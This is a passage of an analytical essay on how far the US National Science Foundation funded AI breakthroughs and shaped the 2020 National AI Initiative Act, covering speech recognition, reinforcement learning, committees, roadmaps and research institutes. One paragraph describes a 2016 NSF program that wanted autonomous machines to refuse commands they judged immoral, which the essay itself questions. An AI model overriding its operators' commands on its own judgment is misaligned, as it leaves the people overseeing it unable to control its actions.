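At Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, Yann LeCun worked on neural networks that read handwritten digits, and the technology ended up in machines that read checks. AT&T probably paid for most of the research. NSF says it funded the breakthrough, but it cites no award and names no researcher, so the claim can't be checked. It could be true in the sense that some of the team had held NSF grants or fellowships elsewhere. More than any of NSF's other examples, this one needs a grant number on one of the digit-recognition papers to show that NSF paid for the work.

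### Recommendations and web search

Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar tastes. In his testimony, Kurose credited NSF-funded researchers with originating the technique, which Netflix and Amazon use to make recommendations. He named no researchers or grants, so his testimony shows at most that NSF supported some of the people involved.

Google is a better-documented case. Douglas quotes a 2021 NSF newsletter crediting the agency's Digital Libraries Initiative with supporting a project that led to the company. The project was at Stanford, where NSF provided $4.5 million. Larry Page and Sergey Brin were graduate students working on it when they devised PageRank, a way of ranking web pages by the links between them, and they tested their search engine on equipment that NSF had partly paid for. This is good evidence that NSF funded some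 of the work, but weaker evidence that it contributed to AI, because PageRank is a method for web search. The grant contributed to AI mostly through what Google later did with its profits, including buying DeepMind.

### Speech recognition

DARPA and industry led the work on speech recognition. Bell Labs had systems that recognized single spoken digits in the 1950s. According to the National Research Council, Lawrence Roberts of DARPA started the agency's 1971 speech program against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker, but settled for a goal of 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room. A Carnegie Mellon system came close to the goal and may have exceeded it. But DARPA had not agreed in advance how to test the systems, and ended the program amid arguments over whether it had succeeded.

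The program's most useful idea was to recognize speech using probabilities, such as how likely one word is to follow another. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students, used this approach at Carnegie Mellon, where they had moved to work on speech. It soon did better than the systems of most other teams, which relied on rules of English and facts about the speaker. The Bakers went to IBM in 1975, where their software needed about an hour to decode one sentence, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA contracts supported the company from 1986, and in 1997 it released dictation software with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

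DARPA also organized annual tests in which every team worked on the same tasks. Successful techniques spread quickly between teams, though critics thought the tests narrowed the range of ideas. NSF would have found it hard to organize such tests with separate grants to individual professors.

NSF claims some credit for speech recognition because it supported research on the mathematics of random processes. It names Monroe Donsker, Srinivasa Varadhan and Daniel Stroock, who worked on the subject in the 1970s and 1980s. Speech systems use models of random processes, but the Bakers had a working statistical system by 1975, so much of the mathematics that NSF cites came too late to help them build it. NSF has funded probability theory since the 1950s, and some of the earlier work may have mattered more, but NSF doesn't say which.

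### Students and unfashionable ideas

NSF's defenders can argue that most of what grants do can't be seen by tracing single inventions. Grants pay for students, who take what they learn to other universities and companies. Grants also keep a line of research going when few people believe in it.

NSF grants helped train many computing researchers. In fiscal 2017 CISE's awards supported 6,539 graduate students and 489 postdoctoral researchers across all of computing, not just AI, according to NSF (2018). Kurose adds that NSF supported the first American computer science departments in the 1960s. Kathleen McKeown, who works on language processing, calls the students NSF supported "perhaps NSF's most important legacy" in Communications of the ACM's *Special Issue* (2025). NSF supported Luis von Ahn, for example, as a graduate student and again in the early days of Duolingo, the language-learning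 company he co-founded.

Other funders also supported the training of students. Enrollment at the main AI centers grew rapidly in the first decade of DARPA's funding, and the Air Force paid Sutton and Anderson. NSF probably did more to spread training across the country, because it funded many more universities. It is unknown how many NSF-funded students would have found other support.

Reinforcement learning is the best evidence that grants protect unfashionable work. Barto and Sutton told Axios (*Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners*, 2025) that their approach had been out of fashion for much of their careers. Other researchers seldom cited their papers at first, and citations rose sharply only much later. NSF deserves credit for funding them through part of that period, but the Air Force took the bigger risk by funding them before there were results to judge.

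Federal reviewers rejected ImageNet, which was an unfashionable idea at the time. Outside review can favor proposals that most experts already find sensible, and the speech program went ahead only because Roberts could ignore a committee. A few cases can't show how often NSF's reviewers reject good ideas, especially since successes are much easier to find. Hager (2025), writing as head of CISE, asked researchers to help "identify and develop these stories" of impact before the directorate's 40th anniversary. Nobody collects stories of grants that led nowhere or of good proposals that were abandoned after a rejection.

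### The 2025 case for continued funding

*Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Computing Research Association, argues that the government should fund a wide range of basic research because nobody can predict where the next breakthrough will come from. That range would include ideas that companies would find hard to make money from. NSF helped to fund the paper, which came out when the federal government was cutting support for universities. Its historical example is Barto's field, reinforcement learning, which it dates to the 1990s and credits to NSF's programs in robotics, robust intelligence, AI and cognitive science.

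The example has a significant error, since it starts the story more than a decade late and so leaves out the Air Force, but the general argument doesn't depend on it. A stronger objection is that AT&T and IBM paid for long-range research on digit and speech recognition when products were years away. Taufer and colleagues could answer that companies now have more reason to focus on their own products. They also point out that 71 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41 percent in 2011, and worry that universities will have too few people to train the next generation.

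Barto's own version of the argument is better because it credits both the Air Force and NSF. He compares research funding to the choice a reinforcement learning program faces between trying something new and repeating what has worked. A program that never tries anything new gets stuck. Barto wants a mix of basic and applied research, either within one agency or across several. His career supports having several, since the Air Force funded his basic research before NSF did.

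## From NSF programs to the National AI Initiative

President Trump created the American AI Initiative by executive order in February 2019. Congress created the separate National AI Initiative through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The claim that NSF laid the groundwork refers to the National AI Initiative. The evidence for this claim is strong for the Act's research institutes, which closely resemble a program NSF was already running, and fairly strong for its committees. It is weaker for safe and trustworthy AI, and NSF's programs explain little about why Congress passed the Act.

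### The order and the Act

The executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) told agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority in their budgets and to report what they spent on it. It specified no sums, and agencies were to budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization". The American Action Forum noted in *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) that the level of research spending was still undecided, and that the president could not set it without Congress. The order mentions NSF by name once, in a list of six agencies that were to give AI work priority on their high-performance computers.

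NSF has a much larger place in the Act, whose text is in the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). Congress required NSF to:

- fund AI research, including work that contributes to trustworthy AI, and AI education from school upward
- run a program of AI research institutes and connect them in a network
- set up a task force with the White House science office to plan a shared national supply of computing power and data for AI researchers
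- help universities to hire AI faculty, and give fellowships in technology ethics to scholars in fields such as law and social science
- try out faster grants, with short proposals and internal review, using AI as the first topic.

Congress authorized $868 million for NSF's AI work in 2021, rising to $1.055 billion in 2025, or about $4.8 billion over the five years. The 2021 figure is 70 percent more than NSF's AI budget for fiscal 2020, although the two may not cover the same activities. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately.

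Some items on this list build on work NSF was already doing. Congress told the agency to use its existing programs to improve AI teaching and to coordinate the AI research its directorates were funding. The faster grants differ from NSF's normal practice of relying on outside reviewers.

### Committees and plans

NSF officials helped run the government's AI planning from the start. In June 2016 a White House subcommittee ordered a national plan for AI research, which became the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). Lynne Parker, then head of IIS, and Jason Matheny, director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, co-chaired the task force that wrote it. Kurose co-chaired the computing subcommittee that oversaw them. Of the 17 other people acknowledged in the plan for help with writing, editing and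 reviewing, five worked at NSF, more than at any other agency.

The plan set out seven strategies for federally funded research, focusing on areas that industry was unlikely to pay for. The first was to invest for the long term, the third was to study the ethical, legal and social effects of AI, and the fourth was to make AI systems safe and secure.

In 2016 the federal computing program had no group responsible for coordinating AI research across agencies. By 2018 it had one, and NSF held a leadership position in each of the three main AI bodies. The table combines a chart from Kurose's October 2018 talk with descriptions from a 2019 NSF fact sheet.

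| Body | Role | NSF co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Select Committee on AI | advised the White House on research priorities | France Córdova, NSF director |
| Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI | carried out the Select Committee's work | Jim Kurose and Erwin Gianchandani, head and deputy head of CISE |
| AI working group | updated the 2016 plan | Henry Kautz, head of IIS |

Kurose had also served as assistant director for AI in the White House science office, a post Parker held by the time of the talk. The executive order then put the Select Committee in charge of coordinating the American AI Initiative, so NSF's director was one of the initiative's leaders.

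In June 2019, the Select Committee published the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan: 2019 Update*. The plan had eight strategies, according to Lewis-Burke Associates' *Trump Administration Publishes Updates to National AI R&D Strategy*, and again focused on research that industry would probably not do.

Much of this arrangement went into the Act. Congress required an interagency committee on AI and a strategic plan within two years, updated at least every three years after that. The first aim listed in *H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, House Science Committee Democrats' summary of the House bill behind the Act, is to "formalize interagency coordination and strategic planning efforts". That wording fits the view that Congress was writing into law an existing arrangement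 that NSF had helped build.

Other agencies helped NSF build the initiative. Córdova co-chaired the Select Committee with officials from DARPA and the White House science office, and the subcommittee that ordered the 2016 plan had co-chairs from the White House and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Knowing who chaired the committees also isn't enough to tell whose ideas were adopted. If NSF did dominate them, it gained no advantage under the Act, which has NSF take turns with the Commerce and Energy departments as co-chair of the new committee.

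### Two roadmaps

NSF also paid for outside researchers to propose what the government should fund. CISE supports the Computing Community Consortium, a group that brings computer scientists together to draw up research agendas. In 2009 the consortium published a roadmap for American robotics. The roadmap argued that robots would bring economic benefits, and it set out the research needed to develop them.

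Two years later the government launched the National Robotics Initiative, a program on robots that work beside people. Douglas, writing for the consortium, calls the roadmap "the basis" for the initiative. The consortium has an interest in saying so, but NSF's 2011 call for proposals, *National Robotics Initiative (NRI)*, supports the claim. It describes the roadmap as a "definitive report" by more than 140 experts, written to assess the prospects for a national robotics initiative. It also refers readers to a Defense Department roadmap on unmanned systems and an international survey of robotics, so the consortium's report was not the only influence.

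NSF, NASA, NIH and the Department of Agriculture expected to spend $40 million to $50 million a year on 60 to 75 awards. Some of the program came directly from NSF's earlier work. The call describes the new robots in nearly the same words NSF had used for Robust Intelligence in 2008.

In the summer of 2018 the consortium decided that a roadmap for AI like the one for robotics would be useful, according to Douglas (2020), in *CCC @ AAAS 2020*, and recruited the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence as a partner. Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman led the work, which involved three workshops and more than 100 researchers. *A 20-Year AI Research Roadmap for the US* (Computing Community Consortium, 2019), a set of slides from a January 2019 meeting, lists "guidance for funding agencies and Congress" among the objectives and notes that the robotics roadmap had led to a national initiative.

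The finished roadmap came out in August 2019. Its main proposal was a set of national AI research centers, each with a decade of funding and about 100 faculty, 200 engineers and 500 students. It also proposed laboratories for particular social problems, each with around 50 permanent AI researchers.

NSF published its call for AI research institutes on 8 October 2019, two months after the roadmap. Douglas reports that the call cited the roadmap. But two months is very little time to design a program with four other federal agencies, so NSF had probably begun before the final version appeared. It could have drawn on the interim findings from January. Gil had also sent the government comments in October 2018 for its update of the national plan (Gil 2018, *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*). In the call, NSF gave the updated plan as its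 main justification and added that "visioning activities in the scientific community" had informed the plan.

The institutes were also much smaller than the proposed centers. Each could receive up to $20 million over five years, which would have provided $5,000 a year for each of the 800 people in the roadmap's design. The consortium called the institutes "considerably less ambitious" than its centers but hoped they would be a "down-payment" (Wright (2019), *New NSF Solicitation for National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes!*). The AI roadmap therefore probably strengthened the case for a program that NSF was already planning. There is better evidence that the 2009 roadmap started the robotics program.

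### Safe and trustworthy AI before 2020

NSF's work on safety began modestly in August 2015, when Kurose signed a letter to researchers, *Self-Monitoring and Self-Assessing Intelligent Systems Research* (2015), inviting proposals on AI systems that recognize their own limits and predict their own failures. The usual measures of performance, such as the share of words a speech system gets wrong, are of little use in predicting how well a system will work in the real world. NSF wanted better measures of uncertainty, and systems that could diagnose and repair themselves. It also wanted research on how to ensure that a system behaves properly after deployment, including when it keeps learning or when someone manipulates its inputs.

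These are recognizably problems in AI safety, but the letter came with no dedicated funding. Proposals competed with all others in the Robust Intelligence program for the same budget, so the letter mostly served to let researchers know that the topic was welcome. Hector Munoz-Avila, one of the two program directors listed as contacts in the letter, was also among the five NSF contributors to the 2016 national plan, which included a strategy on safety.

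Kurose's testimony in *Game Changers* (2018) describes an award from around this time for a University of Virginia project on classifiers, programs that sort things into categories, such as harmful and harmless software. An attacker can disguise harmful software so that a classifier labels it harmless. The team was developing ways to predict how well a classifier would resist such attacks and to strengthen it automatically. The project matches the letter's concern with manipulated inputs, although Kurose did not connect the two.

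In 2016 NSF followed with a separate program, NSF's *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)*. It had $16.5 million for 25 to 40 awards, ranging from $350,000 for work on a single component to $1.4 million for complete systems. It was for physical systems such as robots, vehicles and sensor networks, and excluded research relevant only to software. NSF wanted these systems to have five qualities:

- **Cognizant:** aware of their abilities and limits, like a self-driving car that knows when conditions are too bad for it to drive.
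- **Taskable:** able to turn vague instructions into a suitable plan.
- **Reflective:** able to learn from experience and fix their own problems.
- **Ethical:** able to follow social and legal rules, like a drone that turns off its camera when it is pointing into a home.
- **Knowledge-rich:** able to combine several kinds of reasoning, including common sense.

The program was as much about autonomy as about safety. NSF wanted machines that could run for long periods with "minimal or no human operator intervention". It also wanted them to be interruptible, explain themselves and ask for help, which would make them easier to control. The program's ethical systems were also supposed to refuse commands they judged immoral, but this makes a machine safer only if its judgment is good.

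The 2019 program on fairness, which NSF ran with Amazon, dealt more directly with the problems of AI already in use. Its topics included transparency, explainability, accountability and bias. NSF's fact sheet lists no budget or awards for the program, so it is better evidence of NSF's interests than of how much research it funded.

Amazon's role in the partnership is open to objection because the company sells AI systems and so has a stake in what researchers conclude about fairness. Researchers who hope for more of its funding may avoid embarrassing it. The program's stated aim was trustworthy systems that are "readily accepted and deployed", which leaves little room to conclude that some systems should not be deployed at all.

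One reply is that Amazon's money pays for research that might not happen otherwise, and that work on accountability or bias could easily produce results the company dislikes. NSF also had experience with such arrangements, having shared the cost of research programs with Intel, VMware and a semiconductor industry group, though chip and software companies had less to lose from that research than Amazon did from a study of biased AI. Merit review offers some protection if NSF's reviewers choose the projects, but it doesn't limit a company's influence on the topics researchers can propose. The arrangement is easiest to defend when NSF writes the topics itself and also funds critical work without company money.

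These themes partly carried over into later programs. "Trustworthy AI" was the first of six themes in the 2019 institutes call, which also covered AI safety, explainable AI and the testing of AI systems. The Act made leading the world in trustworthy AI one of the initiative's four purposes.

The Act matches NSF's earlier calls less closely in the details. NSF's duties under the Act do not include self-monitoring, the subject of the 2015 letter. The Act's fullest list of technical safety topics, which includes verification, security and control, is in the section on the Department of Energy. The 2016 program was about machines that follow ethical rules, whereas Congress was more concerned with the conduct of researchers. The House bill would have required an ethics statement in every NSF research proposal, but the final Act requires only a report on the options for doing so. The Act also calls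 NSF's decision to commission a study of how to govern computing research "a positive step".

Other agencies were also working on trustworthy AI. The executive order had directed NIST to plan technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems". NSF helped put the subject on the national agenda, but Congress could have picked it up from several sources.

### The research institutes

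The institutes are the best evidence for NSF's influence, because NSF had launched the program and called for proposals before the Act's sponsors introduced their bill. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019) offered between $24 million and $124 million for one to six institutes and about eight planning grants. The total depended mainly on the number of institutes, each of which could cost up to $20 million, or $4 million a year for five years. Eight planning grants of up to $500,000 each added $4 million. The departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Transportation and Veterans Affairs joined NSF in the call.

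The institutes were meant to support teams working on problems too large and slow for an ordinary grant. Each had to advance the basic science of AI and work on a practical use, such as farming or education, that would lead to new scientific questions. NSF was moving partway toward the large, stable centers that DARPA had funded in the 1960s, though it still chose the institutes by competition and merit review.

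The call led to seven institutes in 2020, one more than its stated maximum. According to McGovern's *NSF AI institute for research on trustworthy ai* (2020), NSF funded five and the Department of Agriculture two, each with about $20 million over five years. One of the seven worked on trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal oceanography. NSF's five together cost about $20 million a year, or 4 percent of its AI budget for fiscal 2020.

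The bill that became the Act reached the House on 12 March 2020, five months after NSF's call, and proposed very similar institutes. The Act provides for five-year awards, chosen by merit review, to groups of organizations that focus either on one sector, such as health or agriculture, or on a general problem, such as trustworthiness or the foundations of AI. It requires NSF to run the program and allows every other agency to fund institutes too.

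NSF was already expanding before the Act. It posted a second call, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2020), on 26 August 2020, with proposals due four weeks before the Act became law. Company funding also returned. ASPB's *NSF Announces Second Solicitation to Support National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* reports that Amazon, Intel, Google and Accenture joined as partners.

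The order of events doesn't fully prove that Congress got the idea from NSF. Members of Congress were already working on AI bills in June 2019, according to Lewis-Burke Associates' *White House Releases Updated Strategic Plan for AI R&D* (2019), and NSF may have designed its program partly with those bills in mind. Even so, by the time Congress voted, NSF had a working program with seven institutes, and the Act's version looks much like it.

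### Why Congress acted

NSF's programs can explain the Act's contents better than why Congress wanted an act. Fear of losing to other countries was a strong motive. The executive order repeatedly warns of "strategic competitors", though it does not name China. The first purpose of the Act is to ensure "continued United States leadership" in AI. NSF's grantees used the argument too. The Computing Community Consortium's *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) said that China planned a national AI laboratory costing $1 billion a year and at least four centers costing $50 million a year each. Each center's annual budget would have been more than 12 times that of an NSF institute.

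Advances in industry gave Congress another reason to act. By 2016 machine learning was improving quickly and companies were investing heavily, which made AI important to the economy but left universities behind. The House's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* found that researchers had limited access to good data and computing resources. As introduced, the bill asked only for a government report on computing needs. The final Act went further by creating the task force on shared computing.

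Defense concerns affected both the passage of the Act and its content. Congress passed the *National AI Initiative Act* (2020) as part of the annual defense authorization act. The March bill had left the Defense Department out of its definition of the agencies that could fund institutes, and none of its four stated purposes mentioned defense. In the final version, one of the four purposes is to coordinate AI research among the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

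Some kind of AI law was likely even without NSF's earlier programs, given rivals abroad, rapid progress in industry and a defense bill to carry it. It is much less likely that the law would have given NSF a network of institutes so similar to the one it was already building. Still, in the bill's findings, its sponsors called existing federal investments and funding mechanisms "largely insufficient" for the large collaborations that trustworthy AI would need. That criticism applied to the small, single-professor grants that had been NSF's main way of funding AI for decades.
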